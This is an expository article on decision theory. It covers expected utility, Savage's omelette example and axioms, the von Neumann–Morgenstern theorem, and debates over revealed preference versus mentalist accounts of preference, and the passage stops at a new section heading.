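# How decision theory models an agent: actions, preferences and uncertain consequences

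## The decision model: acts, states, consequences and preferences

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit with what it wants and believes. An agent is anything the theory treats as making choices, usually a person but sometimes an animal, a family, a company or a machine. Most philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on the subject start from expected utility theory. In that theory, an agent scores each available act by averaging the values of its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities, and then takes an act with the highest score.

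Lara Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the idea to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654 about how to divide the stakes when a game of chance ends early. Pascal gave each player the expected value of his stake, which is the sum of each possible prize times its probability. Nicolas Bernoulli proposed a game that shows a problem with using expected value as a general rule for choosing. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if heads comes on the first toss, and it doubles with every toss after that. Each possible outcome adds 50 cents to the expected value (half of $1, a quarter of $2, an eighth of $4 and so on), so the expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few dollars to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replied that people should average the satisfaction that money brings rather than the money itself, and he proposed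 the logarithm of a person's total wealth as the measure. On that scale the game is worth $2 to someone who owns nothing else.

Bernoulli's answer depends on how much satisfaction a thing brings, but nobody can look that amount up, and there is no reason to think it is the same for everyone. Twentieth-century theorists instead started from an agent's preferences between options and worked out which numbers, if any, would fit them.

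### Six eggs

The best-known version of the model comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. In one of his examples, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must either use or waste a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten. Savage allows three acts: break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, exaggerated slightly when he called this the only example in the book that "made Bayesian decision theory respectable". The omelette is the example people remember, but the book also has examples involving a businessman and a bathing suit.

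A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. The example has two states, egg good and egg rotten. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, described in every respect that the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl is the function that assigns a six-egg omelette to the state where the egg is good and no omelette to the state where it is rotten. Savage counts two acts as the same act if they have the same consequence in every state.

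The table gives Savage's six consequences, each with an illustrative utility in brackets. Washing a saucer subtracts one point, and wasting a good egg subtracts half a point.

| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
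| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (7.5) | five-egg omelette (8) |

If the cook thinks there is a 10% chance that the egg is rotten, the bowl scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, the saucer scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, and throwing the egg away scores 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.55. The bowl is narrowly the best act. At a 20% chance, the scores are 8 for the bowl, 8.6 for the saucer and 7.6 for throwing the egg away, so the cook should use the saucer. If *p* is the probability that the egg is rotten, the bowl scores 10(1 − *p*) and the saucer scores 9(1 − *p*) + 7*p*. These are equal when 1 − *p* = 7*p*, so the best act changes from the bowl to the saucer at *p* = 1/8. Throwing the egg away becomes the best act only when *p* exceeds 60%.

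Savage's standard way to fit more realistic decisions into the table was to add states and acts. If the cook doesn't know whether one bad egg ruins an omelette, the table needs four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. If the cook wonders what to do after a disaster, the table needs more acts, such as "break into bowl, and if that goes wrong, have toast", which turn a series of decisions into a single choice of plan.

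### Preferences and utilities

A cook doesn't have figures like these but can compare options, and the formal theory builds on comparisons. An agent weakly prefers one option to another when it ranks the first at least as high as the second. It strictly prefers *f* to *g* if it weakly prefers *f* to *g* but not *g* to *f*. It is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other.

Finding out an agent's preferences takes ingenuity, even in principle. An indifferent agent still has to take something, so a single choice doesn't show whether it preferred that option or was indifferent. Savage suggested adding a tiny bonus to one option and then to the other and watching whether the choice follows the bonus, though he admitted that the tester must already know what the agent would count as a bonus. Making one choice can also prevent the tester from observing another. If a hot man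 picks a swim over a shower and a beer, nobody can then learn which of the other two he would have preferred, because he already has his swim. Savage reports a solution from the economist W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man receives whichever he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank every pair honestly.

Two basic axioms constrain the agent's preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity requires that an agent who weakly prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* also weakly prefers *f* to *h*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that completeness is plausible for a choice among investment portfolios but much less plausible for a choice between teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to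 sixty. Savage was somewhat drawn to a theory that allowed incomparable acts, but guessed that it would lose much power for little gain in realism.

When the set of options is finite, an ordinal utility function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Such a function assigns higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to options the agent is indifferent between. It represents only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order work equally well.

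An ordinal utility function isn't enough to choose an act in the omelette example, because averages depend on the gaps between utilities and an ordinal function contains no information about those gaps. Changing the utility of the ruined omelette from 0 to 6 leaves it the worst of the six consequences and preserves the order of the rest. But at a 20% chance of a rotten egg, the change raises the bowl's average from 8 to 9.2, above the saucer's 8.6, and the bowl stays ahead until the chance reaches one half.

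Expected utility therefore needs an interval scale, on which the relative sizes of differences are meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales for temperature. They have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but if the temperature rose more today than yesterday in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit. Similarly, multiplying every utility in the table by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change any comparison between acts. Such a scale is called unique up to positive linear transformation, which means that if *u* is one acceptable utility function, every other has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero.

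### Measuring utility with lotteries

Frank Ramsey proposed a method in 1926 for measuring how much more an agent prefers one outcome to another, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out a simpler version in 1944. The agent compares a sure outcome with a gamble between a better one and a worse one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose we offer her a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

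The utilities in the omelette table now have a definite meaning. Giving the plain five-egg omelette an 8 assumes that the cook would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking an 80% chance of the six-egg omelette with a 20% chance of no omelette and five ruined eggs. Giving the six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash a 9 assumes that she would accept at most a 10% risk of that worst outcome to avoid washing the saucer.

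These numbers measure the utility of a consequence only relative to other consequences, and they don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers might rank every lottery between the three cities the same way, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities.

The method also assumes that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed that assumption by showing which preferences over lotteries can be represented this way. A lottery here is a finite set of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. The prizes can themselves be lotteries, and multiplying and adding the probabilities reduces such a lottery to a simple one. For example, a 60% chance of a lottery that gives a 70% chance of the car, and a 40% chance of one that gives a 20% chance of the car, amounts to a 50% chance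 of the car. The theorem requires the agent's preferences to satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who weakly prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r* also weakly prefers *p* to *r*.
- Continuity: if *q* ranks between *p* and *r*, there is some mixture of *p* and *r* that the agent finds exactly as good as *q*.
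- Independence: the agent weakly prefers *p* to *q* exactly when it weakly prefers a mixture of *p* and *r* to a mixture of *q* and *r* in the same proportions, whatever *r* is, so long as *p* and *q* keep some weight.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function *u* on outcomes, unique up to positive linear transformation, such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of *p*(*x*) · *u*(*x*) over its outcomes *x*. Conversely, the preferences of any agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfy the axioms.

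Continuity guarantees that there is a point of indifference for the measuring procedure to find. The axiom can seem wrong when one of the outcomes is death, because it implies that an agent who prefers $10 to nothing would accept some small chance of dying to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people cross the road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. A cook who would rather have six eggs and a saucer to wash than five eggs and no saucer should keep that preference if a coin toss might send her out to a restaurant in either case. Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms, and many people violate it in choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

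Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proves the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of the reasoning. The computer doesn't check the choice of axioms, and Li's continuity axiom is too strong as worded. It requires some mixture of *p* and *r* to be strictly better than *q* even when *p* and *q* are equally good and *r* is worse. Independence rules this out, because mixing *p* with something worse can't improve it. Taken literally, Li's axioms fit only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries. The problem goes away if the condition applies only where the agent strictly prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r*.

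### Reading beliefs off bets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent knows the probabilities, but a cook or a mountaineer doesn't. A mountaineer who wonders whether the weather will hold may have statistics for the region, but she must still judge how far they apply to this mountain on this day. Savage's theorem covers agents who don't know the probabilities. It derives both the utilities and the probabilities from preferences between acts alone.

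For an act *f*, write *f*(*s*) for its consequence in state *s*, *P*(*s*) for the probability of that state and *u* for utility. When there are finitely many states, Savage's formula is

*U*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)), summed over all states *s*.

This is the calculation that compared the bowl with the saucer. By Savage's theorem, if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, there is a unique probability function, and a utility function unique up to positive linear transformation, such that the agent weakly prefers *f* to *g* exactly when *U*(*f*) is at least *U*(*g*).

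Savage defines one event as more probable than another, for a given agent, when the agent would rather have a desirable prize depend on it. Suppose a man has taken two eggs from his icebox, one brown and one white, and not yet opened them. To find out which he thinks is more likely to be good, Savage proposes letting him choose one and paying him a dollar if it turns out to be good. Whatever happens, the man can swap both eggs for two that are certainly good, so worry about breakfast doesn't affect his choice. If he chooses the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. Savage didn't want to rely on asking the man how confident he felt, because he doubted that the answer would have much to do with how the man acted.

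Bets of this sort only rank events by how likely the agent thinks they are. To put a number on an event's probability, we can compare it with tosses of a coin that the agent regards as fair. If the cook would rather bet a dollar on three heads in a row than on the sixth egg being rotten, she thinks the chance of a rotten egg is below one in eight, and by the utilities in the table she should use the bowl. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences, and comparing the event with groups of them gives her probability to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

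This method can fail when the value of the prize depends on the state. If the prize is a fresh egg instead of a dollar, it is worth more to the cook if the sixth egg is rotten, so she might bet on "rotten" while thinking it unlikely, and anyone who inferred her belief from the bet would get it wrong. Two of Savage's axioms guard against this. The first, P3, requires that the agent rank consequences in the same way whatever the state. Savage illustrates it with a man who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic and doesn't know whether there will be water. Which object the man prefers depends on the place, but Savage counts only full descriptions as consequences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a beach with an unused racket, and the man's preference between those stays the same. The second axiom, P4, requires that the agent bet on the same event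 whether the prize is a penny or a dollar.

Of the remaining axioms, P1 again requires completeness and transitivity, now for preferences over acts. P2 is a formal version of what Savage calls the sure-thing principle, and it plays the same role as independence does for lotteries. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state should make no difference to how the agent ranks them. Savage gives the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. P5 requires only that the agent is not indifferent between everything.

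P6 ensures that events can be divided finely enough to give them numerical probabilities. If the agent strictly prefers *h* to *g*, it must be possible to divide the states into events so improbable that changing the consequence of either act on any one of them, to any other consequence, leaves the preference in place. An agent who can imagine tossing a coin often enough will usually meet this condition. P7 extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. If the agent finds every consequence of *g* at least as good as the act *f*, it must find *g* at least as good as *f*. P5 and P6 make the agent's preferences varied enough for the mathematics to work, but they are hardly requirements of rationality.

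Doubts remain about the definition of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who think one event more likely than another but don't bet accordingly, and a person who doesn't care what happens. The indifferent person might have definite beliefs that no bet would reveal. P5 excludes this case but leaves open what that person's beliefs consist in.

Savage's completeness requirement also means that the agent has to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could perform. Later derivations appeal partly because they are easier to handle. The most popular alternative is due to Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who gave the agent a roulette wheel with known chances and measured both utility and belief against it. Their approach works with finitely many states and has a far simpler proof, as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann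 Representation* (2026) notes. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) stay closer to Savage and obtain his theorem as a special case of a more general one.

### What the table leaves out

Everything so far starts from a finished decision table, but in a real kitchen much of the work goes into making one. Savage noticed that a man might guess differently for a penny than for a dollar because a penny is too little to justify careful thought. He chose to pretend that thinking takes no effort, "though that is far from the truth in actual complicated situations". He also considered treating calculation as one more act to decide on, but suspected that this would lead to an endless regress, since deciding whether to think something over also takes thought.

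An agent that can think without time or effort is never uncertain about a mathematical question that calculation could settle, such as the ten-thousandth digit of pi. If every choice is a choice of plan, this agent should in principle choose a single policy now that covers every contingency for its whole life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. In practice, they limit the problem to what he called a small world, such as one egg and one breakfast, and apply the theory inside it. He had no complete rules for choosing a small world and thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience.

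The acts come from outside the theory as well. Savage says it is perhaps not too great an oversimplification to consider only his three. But the cook could also float the egg in water to test its age, or ask when someone bought it. The best act in the table is only the best of those that somebody thought to include. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, makes the same point with her own example of deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. She calls her table "hopelessly underspecified" because its two columns cover only whether the boat is seaworthy, and it also matters to her whether she will have enough money. She discusses a test from the philosopher James Joyce, which says it is rational to rely on a small table to the extent that one has good reason to think the full table would give the same answer. Thoma objects that a person might sensibly settle for a close answer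 to save effort.

Finally, the table describes a world that doesn't include the agent. The states are conditions beyond her control, and her decision comes from outside that world. This is harmless for the egg, because its condition doesn't depend on what the cook does with it, but a boat's condition can depend on whether someone lives on it. Thoma gives a year on a sound boat a utility of 200, a year on an unsound one 20, and staying at home 100. If the boat has a 40% chance of being sound overall, living aboard scores 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92, so the agent should stay at home. If the chance is 50% given that she moves in, perhaps because she would look after the boat, living aboard scores 110 and she should go. Savage's answer was to describe the states so that no act makes any of them more or less likely, while Jeffrey's rival theory uses probabilities conditional on the act. Neither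 includes the cook's own reasoning in the table, although her reasoning is as much a part of the world as the egg.

### What people use the model for

Whether these omissions matter depends on how expected utility theory is used. In its normative use, it is a standard for judging choices, such as whether the saucer was the right act given what the cook wanted and believed. In its descriptive use, it is a theory of what agents do, which economists apply to things like the demand for insurance. In the closely related interpretive use, philosophers assume that someone is roughly rational and infer her beliefs and desires from her actions. In its prescriptive use, which Thoma calls action-guiding, the theory is a method that the person deciding can use to choose.

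The normative and prescriptive uses are easy to confuse. As Thoma notes, a theory can be right about which acts are rational and still be a poor method for finding them, if people are bad at estimating expected utilities and do better with a simple rule. In the omelette example, the rule "Always use a saucer" needs no probabilities. With the utilities in the table, a cook who follows it is never more than one point of expected utility short of the best act, however likely a rotten egg is. The rule is better advice than the formula if working out the probability is more trouble than washing a saucer.

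Savage thought his axioms could be read as a description of how people make decisions, but only as a "crude and shallow empirical theory". He compared them to logic, which predicts people's beliefs only roughly, because people often make logical mistakes, but is good for catching inconsistencies. He mainly used the axioms "to police my own decisions for consistency".

Suppose a cook's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the probability and utilities that fit them are a one-in-ten chance of a rotten egg and the figures in the table. The theorem establishes that she chooses as if she were averaging those utilities, weighted by those probabilities. It leaves open whether she also has a belief of that strength and desires in those proportions. Thoma calls people who think she does realists. They hold that utility measures something psychological, such as strength of desire. Those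 she calls constructivists regard utilities and probabilities as a convenient way of writing preferences down, which is how Savage presented them. Buchak separates the question of whether preferences define utility or merely reveal it from the question of whether utility corresponds to anything in the mind. Someone can hold that utility is partly defined by its role in preference and is also psychologically real.

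The same dispute applies to preferences. Some economists take them to be patterns in what an agent chooses, while most philosophers take them to be judgments that explain those choices. Others care less about the cook's psychology than about whether her preferences are consistent. Still others doubt that a model in which thinking is unlimited and takes no time or effort is the right starting point for someone with limited time to make breakfast. They can all accept Savage's theorem and still disagree about what it implies about her.

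## The view that preferences are patterns in choices

Revealed preference theory treats preferences as a way of describing choices, much as Savage treated utilities and probabilities as a way of describing preferences. On this view, an economist who says that a customer prefers soup to salad means only that the customer chooses soup, or would choose it, when both are available. She makes no claim about the customer's cravings, judgments or other mental states. Many economists accept this view, but most philosophers of economics reject it.

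### From Samuelson to Afriat

The economist Paul Samuelson began this line of work in 1938 with an article in *Economica*. By then economists had largely stopped trying to measure satisfaction and used preference orderings instead, but Samuelson complained that their analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from restrictions on observable purchases alone.

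Economists now call his restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone chooses *x* when *y* is also available, the choice reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. Under the weak axiom, no other choice by the same person may reveal a preference for *y* over *x*. The table shows what three customers take at a lunch counter that sometimes runs out of a dish.

| Menu | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
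|---|---|---|---|
| soup, salad | soup | salad | soup |
| salad, pie | salad | salad | salad |
| soup, pie | soup | soup | pie |
| soup, salad, pie | soup | soup | (no observation) |

Ana satisfies the axiom, and utilities of 3 for soup, 2 for salad and 1 for pie reproduce all her choices. Ben breaks it by taking soup when the counter has all three dishes but salad when the pie runs out. Leaving ties aside, no utility function fits Ben's choices, because soup would need both a higher and a lower number than salad.

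Cleo chose soup over salad, salad over pie, and pie over soup. These choices form a cycle, but they satisfy the weak axiom because each involves a different pair of dishes. She would violate the axiom only if she also chose from the full menu, where any dish she took would be one she had already rejected for another. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length.

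*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes what Samuelson and Houthakker proved about demand. Samuelson could show from the weak axiom that the shopper won't buy more bread if its price rises and she receives enough money to make up for it. Utility theory also implies a symmetry. With the same kind of compensation, a small rise in the price of butter changes the demand for bread by as much as an equal rise in the price of bread changes the demand for butter. Samuelson could not derive this, and in 1938 he doubted that it was important. Houthakker derived it from the strong axiom, so the choice-based theory now had the same implications for demand as ordinal utility theory. The theory had begun as an attempt to get rid of utility, but it ended up establishing when a utility function exists. In 1950 Samuelson said that he had always wanted a theory with the same empirical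 implications as utility theory and a firmer basis in observation.

Both men assumed that an observer knows what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, but real data consist of a finite list of purchases. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, discussion paper 1964, journal article 1967) addressed that case. *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) credits Afriat with the first necessary and sufficient conditions for such a list to fit a utility function.

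In Afriat's setting, a shopper who buys a basket reveals a preference for it over every basket that would have cost no more at the same prices. These comparisons can form chains. His condition, now known as the generalised axiom, applies whenever a chain leads from basket A down to basket B. It requires that A was not strictly cheaper than B on the occasion when the shopper bought B. If the data meet this condition, then each purchase *t* can have a utility number *U*ₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

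*U*ₛ − *U*ₜ ≤ λₜ · *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

Here *x*ₜ is the basket bought on occasion *t* and *p*ₜ is the list of prices, so *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) is how much more basket *s* would have cost on that occasion. The number λₜ is the utility of one more dollar on occasion *t*. The inequality therefore means that the utility of basket *s* can exceed that of basket *t* by at most the utility of the extra money. The utility of any other basket *x* is the lowest value of *U*ₜ + λₜ · *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ) across all the purchases.

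Suppose a shopper always wants more of something, and some utility function fits her purchases. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) point out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that, by the theorem, a continuous, always increasing and concave function then fits them too. Concave means that extra units never become more valuable as she gets more of them. With ordinary prices and budgets, therefore, no list of purchases could show that her utility lacks these properties.

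### Predicting the next basket

A shopper buys only apples and rolls. In the first week apples cost $1 and rolls $2, and she buys four apples and two rolls. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and four rolls. She spends $8 each week, and the other week's basket would have cost $10, so neither basket is revealed preferred to the other. Setting both utility numbers to 0 and both values of λ to 1 satisfies Afriat's inequalities. The utility of *a* apples and *r* rolls is then the smaller of *a* + 2*r* − 8 and 2*a* + *r* − 8.

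In the third week apples and rolls both cost $1 and she has $6 to spend. Of the baskets she can afford, the function is highest at three apples and three rolls, so that is the prediction. Other functions that fit the first two weeks equally well may give different predictions, but the generalised axiom limits the range. Suppose she bought five apples and one roll. That basket would have cost $7 in the first week, when she spent $8 on four apples and two rolls instead. In the third week four apples and two rolls would cost exactly $6, so choosing five apples and one roll would break the axiom. Any shopper who obeys the axiom and spends the whole $6 must buy between two and four of each.

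Economists use the same procedure with more goods and more data. They estimate a utility function from observed choices, then use it to predict choices from menus they haven't observed. Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?*, reports that observed choices give tight limits on how demand responds to price changes, and that the limits work well in practice.

Real purchases seldom satisfy the axiom perfectly. If the shopper had bought the two baskets in the opposite weeks, she would have broken it by spending $10 each time when the other basket cost $8. Afriat's efficiency index measures how large the violation is. Her score would be 0.8, meaning she could have been just as well off with four fifths of the money. A good score means little if almost any behaviour would earn it, so researchers also simulate shoppers who spend their budgets at random. Demuynck and Hjertstrand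 describe a summary measure that subtracts the share of random shoppers who pass from the share of real ones who do. If 90% of real shoppers pass and so do 85% of random ones, we learn very little about the real ones from the test.

### Three claims with one name

This mathematics does not settle what a preference is. Beck separates three things that people call revealed preference theory. The first is the research programme from Samuelson to Afriat, with its tools for building utility functions from choices. The second is the thesis that economists should use only data on choices as evidence and ignore brain scans, questionnaires and what people say about themselves. The third is the thesis that a preference in an economic model is a pattern in choices and nothing more. Beck thinks the tools are useful and rejects both theses.

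The thesis about what preferences are applies only to the technical use of the word "preference". An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her state of mind. The thesis gives some support to the one about evidence, since someone who uses the word only for patterns in choices has a reason to study choices. But other evidence can still be relevant. If a brain scan helped to predict what people would buy, it would be evidence about a pattern in their choices.

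The best-known defence of both theses is "The Case for Mindless Economics", which the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer circulated in 2005 and published in 2008. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, describes it as a response to behavioural economists, who wanted economic models to include more psychology. Gul and Pesendorfer argued that economics should describe and predict choices and leave their psychological causes to others. For them, saying that someone prefers *x* to *y* means that she would choose *x* over *y* given the opportunity, and "utility maximization" is a synonym for "choice".

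Gul and Pesendorfer accepted, in a passage that the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quoted, that economists take ideas from psychology and respond to experiments that challenge their assumptions about behaviour. But they objected to using brain evidence directly to reject economic models. Bryan Caplan, on the economics site Econlib (2006), agreed that a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but thought Gul and Pesendorfer came close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

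Their definition also has trouble with preferences that nobody could act on. In game theory, a player's best move depends on how she ranks outcomes that only her opponent can bring about. Moscati notes that critics found the same problem in Gul and Pesendorfer's own 2001 model of temptation, which makes assumptions about how people rank situations they can't choose between. In *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, Schipper (2009) argues more generally that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal, and so already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices. The philosopher Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer by reading "choice" as the behaviour of whole markets, where individual quirks matter less. Moscati replies that this reading doesn't help us understand the many economic models of individual decisions.

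### Why leave the causes out?

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) gives a milder defence that doesn't depend on distrust of the mind. She starts from the fact that people choose for varied reasons, including habit, impulse, a sense of obligation and long deliberation. Psychologists have found that consumers use different strategies in different situations, but disagree about which theories explain this. An economist whose model leaves out the process behind choices doesn't have to choose between these theories, and the model won't fail just because a psychological theory does.

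Leaving out the causes also lets the model cover more agents. Researchers have applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and non-human primates, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. The philosopher Francesco Guala extends the list to committees, robots and jellyfish. Thoma holds that an agent only has to respond consistently to what it believes or registers about its surroundings.

Some agents don't meet that condition. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that economists who treat a household as a single chooser often find that its purchases break the rules. So to explain what a household buys, researchers often have to model its members separately, each with their own preferences and share of the spending.

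Moscati agrees with Thoma about the benefits of leaving causes out, but complains that she doesn't weigh them against the costs. Thoma allows that economists may need to examine the causes when people systematically violate the theory. Beck argues that a theory can be just as general while treating preferences as mental states, so long as it defines them by what they do and leaves open how a brain does it. If he is right, Thoma's reasons support keeping detailed psychology out of the model, but they don't show that preferences are only patterns in choices.

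### The diner who ate wasabi

Critics object more directly that choices reveal preferences only to an observer who knows what the agent believes. In an example Beck borrows from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what he does at the next meal, because his beliefs have changed since the first meal even though his preferences haven't.

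Consumer theory avoids the problem by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying. Savage's theory allows for uncertainty about the state of the world, but it requires the observer to know which acts the agent thinks she is choosing between. If the man betting on the brown or the white egg had the rules backwards, Savage would draw the opposite of the correct conclusion from his choice.

Defenders can reply by describing Sam's options as he sees them. He chose what he took to be avocado, so his choice doesn't reveal any preference about wasabi. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that this brings some psychology into the theory, but only in the description of the options. As Beck reports her proposal, the description must fit what the agent believes about her options. It must also include any feature that affects her choices, meaning that she would sometimes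 choose differently if she believed the feature was absent. The description of Sam's options should therefore include what he thinks the paste is made of, but probably not the colour of the spoon. A preference is still a choice between options, but the options are now described in this way.

Guala thinks that a behaviourist who makes this move defeats her own purpose, because she now needs the psychological concepts she meant to eliminate. Beck also asks why some features change Sam's choices and others don't, and he thinks the obvious answer is that Sam cares about flavour and not about spoons. If so, Thoma's rule picks out the same features as a rule based on what the agent's preferences respond to. Thoma avoids the word "preference" but still relies on information about what motivates Sam.

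This objection is weaker than it looks. An observer could find out which features matter by changing the label on the dish and the colour of the spoon and watching what Sam does, without any theory of why. Thoma could say that the features that matter belong in the description because predictions fail without them. Guala's objection is harder to answer, at least for anyone who wants to use only data on choices. The observer needs to know that Sam thought the paste was avocado, and the easiest way to find out is to ask him.

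### Can a pattern explain its own instances?

Economists often say that people choose things because they prefer them. If preferring soup is the same thing as choosing it, then "Ana chose soup because she preferred it" means that she chose soup because she chose soup. Beck and other critics conclude that preferences must be something other than choices, since nothing can cause itself.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the critics rely on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She proposes instead that explaining facts means unifying them, by bringing many separate facts under one pattern. For example, a single ranking of 100 dishes determines what someone will take from each of 4,950 pairs, and Ana's lunch becomes one case of that pattern. But the owner of the lunch counter can't learn from the ranking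 what would get Ana to order the pie.

Some philosophers have tried to use the interventionist account of causation to give revealed preferences a causal role. On this account, *X* causes *Y* if changing *X*, without otherwise disturbing the things that affect *Y*, would change *Y*. One choice can clearly cause another in this sense. In Beck's example, turning on the gas leads him to light the stove. The question is whether preferences in decision theory are linked in this way. By the independence axiom, if Ana chooses soup over salad, she should also choose a ticket that gives her soup if a coin lands heads over one that gives her salad if it lands heads, when both give her nothing on tails. Defenders of this approach say that her first choice causes her second.

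To test this, we would have to change the first choice and nothing else. Beck suggests a scene like the one in the Marx Brothers' film *Duck Soup* in which a lemonade vendor keeps reaching for his own hat and ending up with another. Suppose Ana reaches for the soup and somehow ends up with the salad. Whatever made her reach for the soup has not changed, so she will still take the soup ticket. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever causes both, and Beck thinks that economists mean this shared cause when they use preferences in causal explanations.

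Another reply is that circumstances cause choices, and a preference summarises which circumstances lead to which choices. Beck tests this reply on an example from Guala. Tony and Vince both refuse to help pay for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will contribute, and he is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't pay even if everyone else did. A defender of the view can tell them apart, because Tony would contribute if he expected others to and Vince wouldn't. But this makes Tony's expectations part of his circumstances, so the view again relies on psychology.

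Tony's regret is a reason to think, before anyone sees him change his behaviour, that he would pay if his neighbours did. Someone who takes preferences to be mental states can explain why, since the regret shows what Tony wants. Beck argues that a behaviourist cannot. A behaviourist could perhaps learn from experience that people who express regret tend to join in later, but then she would be using evidence other than choices.

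Guala himself thinks preferences are dispositions to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. He distinguishes these dispositions from both patterns of behaviour and mental states. Tony's disposition depends on his psychology, while a committee's might depend on its voting rules. Guala thinks this variety explains why economists are reluctant to commit to an account of what preferences are.

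## The view that preferences are mental states that explain choices

Mentalism is the view that the preferences, utilities and probabilities in decision models represent mental states. On this view, Sam's liking for avocado cream can stay the same while he changes his mind about what is in the dish, and it can help cause him to pick up the spoon. Mentalism therefore avoids the objections about belief and causation raised against revealed preference theory, and most philosophers who write about decision theory accept some version of it.

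The philosopher David Lewis gave the view its best-known statement in 1974, when he wrote that decision theory works out the consequences of "well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice" (quoted in Thoma). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He wants coffee, and he believes that Starbucks has some and the office has none. His belief and desire cause him to go, and they also show why going makes sense from his point of view. Decision theory replaces the desire with a utility function and the belief with probabilities, so it also applies if Franz thinks there is a 30% chance that Starbucks is closed.

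Philosophers who agree with Lewis still disagree about what sort of mental state a preference is.

### Everything that matters to the chooser

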